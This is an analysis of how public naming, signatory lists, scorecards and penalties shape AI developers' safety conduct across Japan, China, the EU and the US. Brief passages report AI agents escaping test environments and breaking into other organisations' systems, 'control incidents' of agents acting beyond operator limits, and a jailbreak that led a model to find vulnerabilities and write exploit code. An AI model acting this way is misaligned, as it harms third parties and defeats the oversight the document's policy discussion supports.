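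To isolate the effect of Japan's action, a researcher would need a change that xAI made only for Japanese users, or one that answered a question only Japan had asked. Other platforms might also have tightened their safeguards after Onoda warned that the government would act if similar problems occurred there. This would resemble the effect of OSHA's press releases on neighbouring workplaces, and it would be just as hard to separate from fear of regulators in Europe and California.

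### From guidance to orders

Asia Today's *日자민, AI법 벌칙 검토…딥페이크·저작권 침해 대응 강화* describes a proposal that a subcommittee of Japan's governing Liberal Democratic Party drafted earlier in 2026. The subcommittee noted that the government could ask companies for reports but had little means of making them answer, and it called for penalties for those that refused.

The subcommittee was particularly concerned about foreign services that generated images resembling Japanese anime and manga characters. It wanted the providers to explain what data they had trained on and how they prevented such images. It noted that the EU can penalise companies that withhold information, and feared that Japan would learn less than Europe from the same developers.

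Cyberattacks added to the pressure. In June the Japanese government published a revised AI strategy that warned of attacks using AI, and it had Anthropic's Claude Mythos in mind among other models, according to Jiji Press' *Japan seeks global alliance with developers to curb AI risks*. In the version approved in July, the cabinet promised to constantly review the rules, including the AI Promotion Act.

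On November 27, 2026, a government panel presented the outline of a bill to amend the Act. Jiji Press' *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026) reports that the state's authority under the existing law "is said to be weak". Infobae's *Japón prepara multas para las empresas de IA, incluidas las extranjeras* (2026), which draws on several Japanese and foreign news reports, adds that providers can choose whether to answer government inquiries and that the outline acknowledges some did not cooperate. The table compares the Act with the outline.

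| | AI Promotion Act (2025) | Outline of November 27, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Any business that develops, provides or uses AI products | Providers of high-performance services with enough users in Japan to pose a risk |
| Main duties | Cooperate with government measures | Block answers that help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, nuclear and similar threats; report serious harm |
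| If a company does not correct a fault | More guidance | A recommendation, then a binding order |
| Penalty | None | For disobeying an order or a demand for a report |

The outline does not yet set a minimum number of users for a service or a deadline for reporting incidents. It suggests the computing power used in training as one possible measure of performance. For reporting, it mentions California's usual 15-day deadline and the 72-hour deadline in laws due to take effect in New York and Illinois in 2027. The government would put technical details in guidelines, which it can revise as models change. It plans to consult the public and send the bill to parliament in 2027.

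The outline does not name the companies it would cover. Jiji thinks officials had OpenAI and Anthropic in mind, and a South Korean newspaper cited by Infobae adds Google, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

Japanese lawyers call these penalties indirect. The government would first recommend that a provider correct a problem, then order it to do so if it ignored the recommendation without a good reason, and punish it only if it disobeyed the order. The government could not fine a provider simply because its model had helped someone attack a computer network. The same would apply to a provider that refused a demand for information. Tuoi Tre News' *Japan to revise AI law to introduce penalties* (2026) describes the same sequence. The voluntary system would continue for most companies.

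The outline is weak evidence about whether naming works, because officials mainly complained that companies withheld information. Without that information, a government does not know enough to accuse anyone fairly, and a company accused by mistake can embarrass it. Infobae does not name the providers that refused to cooperate. If the government did not publish their names either, it gave up the publicity that FPF thought would make the Act work. It may have worried that naming them would make other companies less willing to talk to it.

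Even the new powers might not give officials the information they need. According to Infobae, earlier reports had suggested that officials could inspect the premises of companies with weak safeguards, but the outline proposes only to consider whether they need that power. If they get it, the outline proposes to limit it and protect trade secrets. Japan's AI Safety Institute might do the technical investigations. Without inspections, officials would depend largely on what a company reports about its own model, and a fine for not answering does little to ensure that the answers are complete.

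### Why mild steps need harsher ones

The outline follows a well-known theory from *Responsive Regulation* (1992), in which Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite described enforcement as a pyramid. Regulators use persuasion at the base, where most cases end. Above that are warnings, fines, criminal charges and, at the top, loss of a licence. Regulators start at the bottom, move up when a company refuses to cooperate, and move back down when it cooperates. Ayres and Braithwaite argued that persuasion works better when a regulator can impose harsher measures. They also thought the middle steps were essential, because a regulator whose only penalty is closing a company will seldom dare to use it, and companies know this.

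The cost model can show how a harsher step strengthens a milder one. Suppose officials publicly recommend a change that would cost a company c. If the company ignores them, the bad publicity costs it L, and officials then issue an order with probability r. Defying the order would cost the company F, which includes the fine and any business lost by openly breaking the law.

If c is smaller than F, the company would obey an order once it came. Ignoring the recommendation then costs L + rc, so complying at once is cheaper when c < L + rc, which is the same as

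c < L / (1 − r).

If c is larger than F, the company would rather defy the order, so it complies with the recommendation only when c < L + rF. The table shows the most a company would spend, in millions of dollars, to comply immediately if ignoring the recommendation costs it $1 million in reputation.

| Chance that an order follows (r) | Defying an order costs $0.6 million | Defying an order costs $20 million |
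|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.5 | 10.0 |

The publicity is the same in every case, but the company will spend ten times as much to avoid it when a credible order and a large penalty back it up, because the company expects to have to make the change anyway and gains little by waiting. If the penalty is small, even a 90% chance of an order raises the most the company will spend only from $1 million to $1.5 million.

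The left-hand figure is close to what Japan may adopt. The newspaper Nikkei reported that fines could reach 100 million yen, or about $627,000, though the outline gives no amount and refers to Japan's other digital laws as a guide. Anthropic's annualised revenue was $47 billion when it filed for its share sale, and at that rate it would take in $627,000 in about seven minutes. An order could still cost a developer far more than the fine if Japanese banks or ministries refused to buy from a supplier that was openly breaking the law. Most of the pressure would then again come from reputation, but the publicity would concern a clear breach instead of a disputed judgement about safety.

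Japan already uses this sequence for online platforms. In July 2026 the communications ministry publicly issued corrective recommendations to X, Google, Meta and two Japanese companies after finding that their reports on how they moderate harmful content did not meet legal requirements (Mahmud, 2026, *Japan tells X, Google to improve transparency on tackling harmful online content*). If they fail to comply without good reason, the ministry can issue formal orders. The companies will probably comply because they know exactly what to fix and adding missing information to a report takes little work.

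The sequence also has a weakness, which Japan had just tried to correct in its privacy law. Businesses could keep what they had earned while breaking the rules if they stopped when the regulator told them to, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Fine Repeat Personal Info Rule Violators*. They therefore had little to lose by breaking the rules until the regulator noticed.

In July 2026 Japan's parliament gave the privacy regulator the power to order a company to pay an amount corresponding to the money it received from a violation. Mondaq's *Amendments To The Act On The Protection Of Personal Information Promulgated* lists the conditions, which include a failure to take reasonable care, significant harm and more than 1,000 people affected.

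The AI outline has a similar gap, since a provider would face no penalty for a failure that it corrected when told to. An order also tells a company exactly how to avoid a penalty. The gap matters more for AI than for an incomplete report, because a model could help with a serious attack before officials made their first recommendation. The government apparently accepts this risk to avoid discouraging research, as Infobae reports that the outline rules out direct penalties for how companies develop and use AI.

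### China's lists of apps

Chinese regulators publish names far more routinely than Japanese regulators and can follow up with much harsher measures. They list apps that break the rules on personal data, describe the violations and set a deadline for correcting them. On May 21, 2021, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, named 105 apps, including the video app Douyin and Microsoft's Bing and LinkedIn, and gave their operators 15 working days to correct the violations.

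China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, allows authorities to suspend or shut down an offending app. For serious violations they can fine a company up to 50 million yuan or 5% of its previous year's revenue. The Cyberspace Administration has used such powers against a leading company, ordering app stores to remove the ride-hailing app Didi in July 2021 and fining Didi about 8 billion yuan a year later.

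In the cost model, r and F are both large, and a company that fixes the fault can expect the matter to end there. Such a list is as much a formal notice to the operator as a warning to the public. Its effect on reputation may be small, because a user who sees 105 popular apps on one list learns little about which to avoid.

These lists concern faults that are easy to correct, such as collecting data that an app does not need or failing to explain why it collects them. A chatbot's operator can fix these without changing the model. Naming companies would work less well for dangerous abilities or weak safeguards, because they are harder to measure. Even a high rate of correction among listed apps would be weak evidence that publicity works without penalties, because every operator on the list knows that the regulator can remove its app.

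## Public lists of signatories and public scorecards

China's lists of apps name companies that broke the rules, while the European Commission's list names AI developers that signed its code of practice, which puts pressure on those that have not signed. A signatory may win customers who want a careful supplier, and perhaps some goodwill from regulators.

How much customers can learn from a developer's absence from a list depends on which developers sign. Suppose 20 of 100 developers are careless, and 90% of the careful ones and 30% of the careless ones sign a code. Then 6 of the 78 signatories are careless (about 8%), against 14 of the 22 others (64%). But careless developers may want the label more, because they have more criticism to deflect. If 80% of them sign and only half of the careful ones do, 16 of the 56 signatories are careless (29%), against 4 of the 44 others (9%). A customer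 who trusts this list is more likely to choose a careless developer than one who ignores it. The American chemical industry had a similar problem in the 1990s.

### The chemical industry's pledge

In the 1980s, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Most of the public did not distinguish between chemical companies, so the disaster hurt them all. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. In October 1989, the industry's main trade association launched Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt.

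The programme had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 practices. King and Lenox explain in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that the codes prescribed activities but did not set targets for results. One code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount, so a company could comply by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and no outsider had to check. The association could expel members but had never expelled one for falling short.

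King and Lenox used official data on toxic emissions from 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, estimated how much a plant of a given size and line of business would normally emit in a given year, and compared its actual emissions with that estimate. A company's plants can therefore pollute less every year and still score worse if similar plants improve more. In simplified form, a plant that is expected to emit 100 units and emits 130 scores +30. If similar plants become cleaner, so that the expected figure falls to 80, and this plant cuts its emissions to 115, its score worsens to +35.

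Members of Responsible Care improved more slowly than non-members. The difference is no longer statistically significant when each company is compared only with itself over time, but few companies joined or left during the period, so this test relied on few cases. King and Lenox are therefore more confident that the programme did not speed up improvement than that it slowed it.

Large and well-known firms were more likely to join, as expected of firms with reputations to protect, but so were firms that polluted more than others in their line of business. Members may have looked dirtier partly because they reported their emissions more carefully. King and Lenox's main explanation, though, is that a shared code works as a "smoke screen". Companies without a shared code would respond to criticism in different ways, and outsiders could learn something from the differences. A shared code lets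 a poor performer point to its membership instead, even in court after an accident, which gives it less reason to improve.

The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. After 1990, non-members improved faster than they had before, while members continued at the same pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to companies outside it. If so, lacking the label may have pushed those companies to improve. This remains a guess, because other pollution rules were also changing in those years.

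The American nuclear industry had a similar association, which its supporters credit with making reactors safer. That association had a government regulator behind it and had twice passed its own assessments to the regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. It also had far fewer companies to watch. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, adds that the whole industry is often harmed by a failure, so each company is tempted to leave the work to others. The chemical association eventually tightened its rules, and by 2002 it had replaced the codes with a new management system and added a security programme that outsiders had to verify (Duke Chronicle, 2002).

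### Who signed the European code

The European Commission published a voluntary code in July 2025 to help developers of general-purpose models show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. The code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last applies only to the few developers whose models are advanced enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

The first list of signatories, in August 2025, had about 26 companies, according to Euronews (2025). A later version, in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, has 21, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. It omits at least one company that was on an earlier version, Accexible. Signatories may withdraw at any time, and the Commission's page does not give reasons for changes. A company that withdraws quietly probably attracts less notice than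 one that publicly refuses to sign.

Meta publicly refused to sign the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created legal uncertainties and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", Euronews reported in July 2025. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and criticized the rest for "overreach", according to TechInformed. For the other two chapters, xAI has to show by other means that it obeys the law. TechInformed also noted that no Chinese company had signed.

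The Commission told companies in advance what refusing would involve. The table combines the Commission's answers to common questions with the law firm Skadden's (2025) summary of the Commission's guidance.

| | Signatory | Developer that has not signed |
|---|---|---|
| Proving compliance | Follows the code | Reports its own measures, for instance by comparing them with the code's |
| Routine supervision | The Commission checks mainly whether it follows the code | It may face more requests for information and for access to its models |
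| Slow start | The Commission assumes good faith and offers help | No such promise |
| Fines | Following the code can count when the Commission sets a fine | No credit for following the code |

Most of these disadvantages are administrative, so the European list is a poor test of whether reputation alone influences developers. Despite these disadvantages, Meta had not signed by the end of July 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Meta earns most of its money from advertising on its social networks, and few people are likely to leave Instagram over a code of practice for AI models. A developer that sells its models to European banks would have more to lose by not signing.

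The Commission has since published a second list, of organisations that signed a code on marking AI-generated content. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* reports more than 180 signatories. With so many names on the list, it is easier to notice when a famous company is missing.

*Article 52* of the AI Act also requires the European Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks when a model meets the criteria, or when it becomes known that it will, but can argue that the model does not belong in the category. The Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page explains how to submit notifications but does not mention a published list, and it is unclear whether one exists. Publishing the list could have mixed effects, because "systemic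 risk" sounds like a warning but also marks a model to buyers as among the most capable.

### Enforcement since August 2026

On August 2, 2026, the European Commission gained the power to demand information, test models, order developers to reduce risks, and take models off the market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. The Commission said beforehand that it would still try informal talks first, and that most developers of the most advanced models had signed the code.

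The European Commission sent its first formal requests for information within weeks. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to August 29, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives August 24. August 24 must be closer, because Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reported the requests on August 26.

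One set of requests asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside testing, and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor taken part in the informal talks. The Commission therefore seems to have picked these companies for their silence, whether or not they had signed the code. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in Europe, says the Commission expected them to have signed it or to comply with its three chapters in another way.

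Later requests concerned specific incidents. In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in November that both companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires. But the Commission had learned of some from the press and did not know how many there had been or which had happened in Europe, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies, perhaps that month or in January.

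Anthropic and OpenAI had both signed the code. Meta, which had not, also disclosed an incident that summer, but the Bloomberg report mentions no plan to investigate it. This suggests that a signature offers little protection once something has gone wrong, though it does not show that refusing to sign is safer, since the incidents may have differed in seriousness. Signatories may still benefit when the Commission sets a fine, but it has not yet fined anyone under these rules.

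### Did signatories keep their word?

The best evidence on AI companies' promises concerns the US list of companies that made voluntary commitments to the White House. Seven companies made eight commitments in July 2023, eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to let outsiders attack their models in search of flaws, to protect model weights (the trained parameters) from theft, and to report publicly on their models' abilities and limits.

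Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the commitments' own wording. They answered each question for all 16 companies from documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. A company scored a point only if its documents showed that it had taken the action described in the question.

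The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, and Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cutoff. The six highest scorers were members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and each scored at least 60%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A low score does not prove that a company broke its commitments. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies did not promise to publish what they did, and they have good reason to keep some security measures secret. Wang and colleagues note that some of the companies largely do not develop models, so a promise to protect model weights had little relevance to them. The commitments also covered only future models more powerful than existing ones, which gave companies another way to say that a promise did not apply.

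A high score also doesn't show that signing changed anything. OpenAI may have done the same things without the White House commitments. To test this, Wang and colleagues would have needed scores from before July 2023, or a group of similar companies that had not signed. Earlier signatories scored higher, but the White House approached the leading developers first, and those had the largest safety teams. The researchers recommend that companies publish a report six months after making such commitments, so that others can see what they changed.

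Researchers have also graded the companies' own safety policies. After a 2024 summit in Seoul, twelve developers published frameworks that explain how they will manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored them on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%. The table shows how far a typical company fell short of the best provisions that any of the twelve had adopted.

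| Part of the framework | Median company | Best score on each criterion, combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The right-hand column is useful because a company cannot easily call a measure impractical when a competitor has already adopted it. The gap is widest for governance, where companies could copy long-established practices such as internal audit. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on that.

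Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their frameworks over time without clearly justifying the change. Many used phrases such as "may consider" that left them free to choose what to do, including whether to pause development. Some measured their risks against those of competitors, so standards could fall across the industry without any company breaking a promise.

The two studies rate the same companies very differently. Anthropic scored at least 60% on its White House commitments and 34% on its framework. The scores differ because the first study measured companies against their own promises and the second against other industries' standards. The second study also examined what companies had written, and a company might do more or less than it writes down. Its researchers work at SaferAI, a group that has since urged the Commission to use its new powers actively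 and early, so they have a stake in showing that voluntary policies fall short. But they published their reasons for each of the 780 scores, so a company can dispute each one.

### The Joint Commitment and consumer law

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a two-page Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Each company is to have internal controls on its models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of its board to receive the reports. The commitment creates no new legal requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, and Trump called it morally binding.

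Meta signed this commitment fourteen months after it refused the European code. The table compares who signed what.

| Company | White House commitments, 2023–24 | EU code | Joint Commitment, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon, IBM, Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta | Yes | No | Yes |
| Nvidia | Yes | No | Yes |
| xAI | No | One chapter | Yes |
| Apple | Yes | No | No |

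Meta may have objected to the content of the European code, as it said. But the code is the only one of the three that an enforcer uses to judge whether companies obey a law, and Meta's record fits the idea that companies sign more readily when signing has fewer consequences. Companies may also find it harder to refuse a president than the European Commission.

The Joint Commitment meets only some of the standards that Wang and colleagues proposed. It requires outside checks, which the 2023 commitments had no mechanism for, but the auditors have to report only to the board, not to the public. It also does not define what makes controls "robust". The signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, according to ANI's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*.

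Some people argue that American law already makes such a promise enforceable. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, repeats their argument that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could punish a company for breaking a public commitment. The FTC can act against companies that deceive their customers. A company that falsely announced it had an independent auditor would be giving customers a false reason to trust it.

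This has worked for privacy. The FTC accused Facebook of breaking its privacy promises and placed it under an order in 2012. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion over charges that it had violated the order. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception, so it issues an order first and then seeks a penalty if the company disobeys, much as Japan has proposed for AI.

A case over the Joint Commitment would be harder to win, because the FTC could easily prove that a company had no auditor but would struggle to show that its controls were not "robust". The President who signed the commitment also has great influence over the agency, and he told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The Cato Institute also notes that the document does not say what the government may do to a company that fails, or whether a good audit would protect it. Officials could therefore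 improvise penalties, as they did in the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

Enforcing promises also affects who makes them. Let G be what a careless company gains in goodwill by signing, and c the cost of doing what it promised. Let d be the chance that the authorities catch and punish a broken promise, and F the cost of that punishment. Signing and ignoring the promise is worth G − dF, and signing and keeping it is worth G − c. The company will sign and keep its word only if

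c < G and c < dF.

Suppose that G is $10 million, c is $50 million and F is $100 million. If d is 1%, the company signs and does nothing, gaining $9 million on average. If d rises to 60%, a broken promise costs $60 million on average, so the company doesn't sign. The list is then more accurate, but the company behaves as before. With d at 60%, it would change its behavior only if signing were worth more than $50 million, for example because large customers bought only from signatories.

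A company can also avoid the problem by promising less. Stelling and colleagues report that a California law, SB-53, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework. A developer that writes "may consider" instead of "will" is harder to fine. Companies used such language before the law existed, but the law gives them another reason to keep using it.

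AI companies have continued to sign public pledges. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* reports that in December 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the signatories of the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles that a British non-profit drafted after King Charles III invited AI companies to a meeting in Scotland. The leading developers have now signed so many documents that readers learn little about any of them from one more signature.

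### Private scorecards

A scorecard can come out every year, whereas a company signs a list only once. The two best-known scorecards of AI companies come from private organizations, so they are not official labels, but their repeated editions show more about change over time than any government list does.

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, publishes the AI Safety Index. The institute collects evidence on each company, including answers to a questionnaire, and a panel of outside experts grades the company from A to F. The table gives the overall grades from the index's first three editions.

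| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C− | C |
| xAI | D− | D | D |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | D | F | D |
| Meta | F | D | D |
| DeepSeek | Not graded | F | D |
| Alibaba | Not graded | Not graded | D− |

None of the six companies in the first edition had a lower grade a year later, and five had risen by at least a third of a grade, though they were still below a B. It is unclear how much the index contributed to these rises. The institute used 42 indicators in the first edition and 33 in the second, and some of the graders changed. Z.ai went from a D to an F and back within a year, probably more because of the grading than its conduct. The companies were also under other pressure to publish safety policies, from their Seoul commitments and the European code.

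The companies made the least progress in the areas where improvement is hardest. In both 2025 editions, no company got better than a D for its plans to keep control of AI systems more capable than people. Publishing a policy or answering a questionnaire is much easier and can also raise a company's overall grade.

Researchers at Stanford and other universities produce the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures only what companies disclose. It consists of 100 yes-or-no questions on topics including training data, computing power and a model's effects on its users. Wang and colleagues modelled their scoring on it.

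| Edition | Developers | Average score | Highest score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | 12 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | 33 |
| December 2025 | 13 | About 40 | 95 | 14 |

The rise in 2024 is the clearest sign that a scorecard changed what companies did. The researchers kept the same 100 questions but asked developers to submit reports on themselves. On average, each developer disclosed previously unpublished information on about 17 questions, which accounts for most of the 21-point rise. The companies could have disclosed this information earlier, and they did so in 2024 because the researchers asked precise questions and were going to publish the answers.

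The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret. The researchers replaced some questions with new ones, such as how companies obtain data and monitor the use of their models. They also added Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, and the group behind the top-scoring model of 2024 dropped out. Some companies did disclose less about their newest models, but the average also reflects the changes in questions and companies.

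A company's score can fall sharply just because the questions changed, even if it discloses as much as before. Suppose a company answers 60 of 100 questions well. The researchers then drop 30 questions, of which it had answered 25 well, and add 30 harder ones, of which it answers 5 well. Its score falls from 60 to 40. Researchers have to revise their questions because old ones become too easy and companies learn to prepare for them. They can keep the comparison fair by also publishing each company's score on the questions that did not change, which in this example would be 35 out of 70 in both years.

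## Whether public labels make developers less willing to cooperate

Scores on the Foundation Model Transparency Index rose in 2024 because developers agreed to answer the researchers' questions. Governments often depend on developers' cooperation too. CAISI could download DeepSeek's models and test them without asking, but most leading American models are closed, and their developers never share some of the most important facts about them outside the company.

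| What officials need | Why they have to ask for it | How they get it |
|---|---|---|
| A model before its release | Nobody outside the company has it | Voluntary agreements in the United States and Britain |
| A version with weaker safeguards | A model that refuses dangerous requests hides what it can do | Developers supply it voluntarily |
| Reports of incidents and near-misses | Many happen inside a developer's own test systems | Voluntary under US federal guidance; EU and Californian law require reports of some incidents |
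| Jailbreaks and patterns of misuse | The developer sees what its users ask for | Mostly voluntary |

CAISI has agreements with five American developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed theirs in August 2024, according to MeriTalk, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers frequently gave CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Such a version would be dangerous if it leaked, and the results could embarrass its developer if CAISI published them without explaining how it got them.

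### Why a label might cost a government information

The argument that labels discourage cooperation has three premises: developers help voluntarily, officials can base a public label on what they learn, and developers who expect this will cooperate less. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raises a related worry that companies that let the government review their models may face more probing questions about their training data and the results of their own security tests.

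The cost model can show when the argument holds. Suppose a developer finds a fault in its own model. If it tells officials, it gains B in goodwill and technical help, but with probability a the report leads to a label that costs it H. If it keeps quiet, the fault comes out anyway with probability e, and the developer then loses H plus X, the extra damage from having hidden it. Telling officials is the cheaper choice when

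aH − B < e(H + X).

Let H be $70 million, as before, with B = $5 million, X = $50 million, a = 0.3 and a chance of discovery e = 0.1. Telling officials costs the developer $16 million on average and silence costs $12 million, so the developer keeps quiet. If the chance of discovery doubles to 0.2, silence costs $24 million on average and the developer tells officials.

The argument therefore depends on the kind of information a developer would disclose. In the summer of 2026, agents from Anthropic and OpenAI broke into other companies' systems. The victims might have noticed, so the two developers gave up little by disclosing the breaches themselves. A near-miss has no victim who might notice it, and if e is zero, the developer in the example will report a fault only if the chance of a label is below about 7%.

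American officials have also started to ask developers to report near-misses. In October 2026 CAISI, under its new name, and two security agencies published ten voluntary practices for developers that train and test AI agents. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that one of them asks developers to share details of "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's limits. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* gives unauthorised financial transactions as an example. A near-miss is an event that posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident, and only the developer is likely to know about it.

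### How free developers are to refuse

No American law requires the five developers to let CAISI test their models, but events in June 2026 gave them reason to think that officials could take strong action against a company that alarmed them.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Both have the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while a small number of trusted partners got Mythos 5 for defensive security work (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Amazon researchers then found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, writing code that showed how to exploit one. The government learned of their report, and on June 12 the Commerce Department imposed export controls. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

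Anthropic tried the same requests on weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, which found the same vulnerabilities. It still trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique. The classifier stops it more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless coding requests. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extremely strong. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30, he cited a new evaluation of the models' "diversion risks", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

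OpenAI agreed to limit its launch of GPT-5.6 two weeks after the controls on Anthropic began. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly called this "bad news". The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that OpenAI had surely noticed what happened to Anthropic, and that the government's testing programme is now "voluntary" in name only. De Mooy also thinks the companies probably calculated that resisting would be worse for them than complying. The think tank often criticises the Trump administration, but the order of events fits its account.

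If this is right, punishing one developer can make another more compliant, contrary to the cooperation argument. But officials can more easily force a company to hand over a model than to be candid. A reluctant developer can deliver its model on time while answering only the questions officials think to ask and withholding the help of its best engineers. Labels would reduce candor and voluntary help, which are the hardest parts of cooperation to observe.

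### What officials have done with what they learned

So far, few American labels draw on information that a developer gave in confidence. The Pentagon listed Chinese companies for their affiliations, and CAISI's critical reports concern models that anyone can download. Test results for closed American models mostly stayed private. The Congressional Research Service notes that CAISI's first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

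Two episodes in 2026 give developers more reason to worry. The Pentagon's memorandum against Anthropic relied partly on what the company had allegedly said at a private meeting in December 2025. The June export controls followed from a security finding by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's own partners. Developers need such findings to repair their safeguards, but a researcher who has seen one lead to an export control within days might hesitate to write down the next.

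Anthropic responded by asking for more such reports. It opened a programme for outside researchers to submit jailbreaks of Fable 5, and began drafting a common severity scale for them with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It had a commercial reason to want the reports, because its safeguards would be weaker if researchers stopped telling it about faults.

In May 2024, Britain's AI Safety Institute avoided labelling developers by publishing tests of five language models under colour names, such as Red and Purple. It found that basic jailbreaks worked on all five and that several answered chemistry and biology questions at about the level of someone with a PhD. The public learned something about the technology without any developer having to explain a bad result.

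It is hard to tell whether this anonymity made developers more willing to cooperate with the institute, since the five models were already public. By the end of 2024 the institute and its American counterpart had also tested Anthropic's updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and published the results under the models' names. Both developers evidently accepted being named, though they had agreed to the tests in advance.

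The institute, now called the AI Security Institute, still names some models and not others. Its joint report with CAISI in July 2026 named the Chinese model Kimi K3, which scored 32.2% overall on tests of hacking ability. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that the leading American models, which the institutes did not name, averaged 76.2%. This fits the cooperation argument, because anyone can download Kimi K3 but the institutes need permission to test closed models before release. The institutes may also have wanted to avoid telling attackers which model hacks best.

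### What protects pilots who report mistakes

American aviation had a similar problem in the 1970s. In December 1974 an airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had nearly made the same mistake. They told their own company, but the warning did not reach other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 the FAA handed the work to NASA, which had no power over them.

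This became the Aviation Safety Reporting System. A pilot, air traffic controller or mechanic sends NASA an account of a mistake or hazard. NASA's analysts may call with questions. They then return the part of the form that names the reporter and publish only an anonymous version. FAA rules forbid the agency to use the reports to punish anyone, except in cases of accidents or crimes. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty even if the FAA learns of it another way, provided the pilot has a clean record for the previous five years.

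NASA has received more than two million reports. The system lowers a in the cost model because officials do not learn who made the mistake and have promised to be lenient if they find out. Pilots also have a selfish reason to report, since the receipt from NASA protects them. The number of reports does not measure how much safer flying became as a result, but pilots did tell NASA about mistakes they had been reluctant to admit to the FAA.

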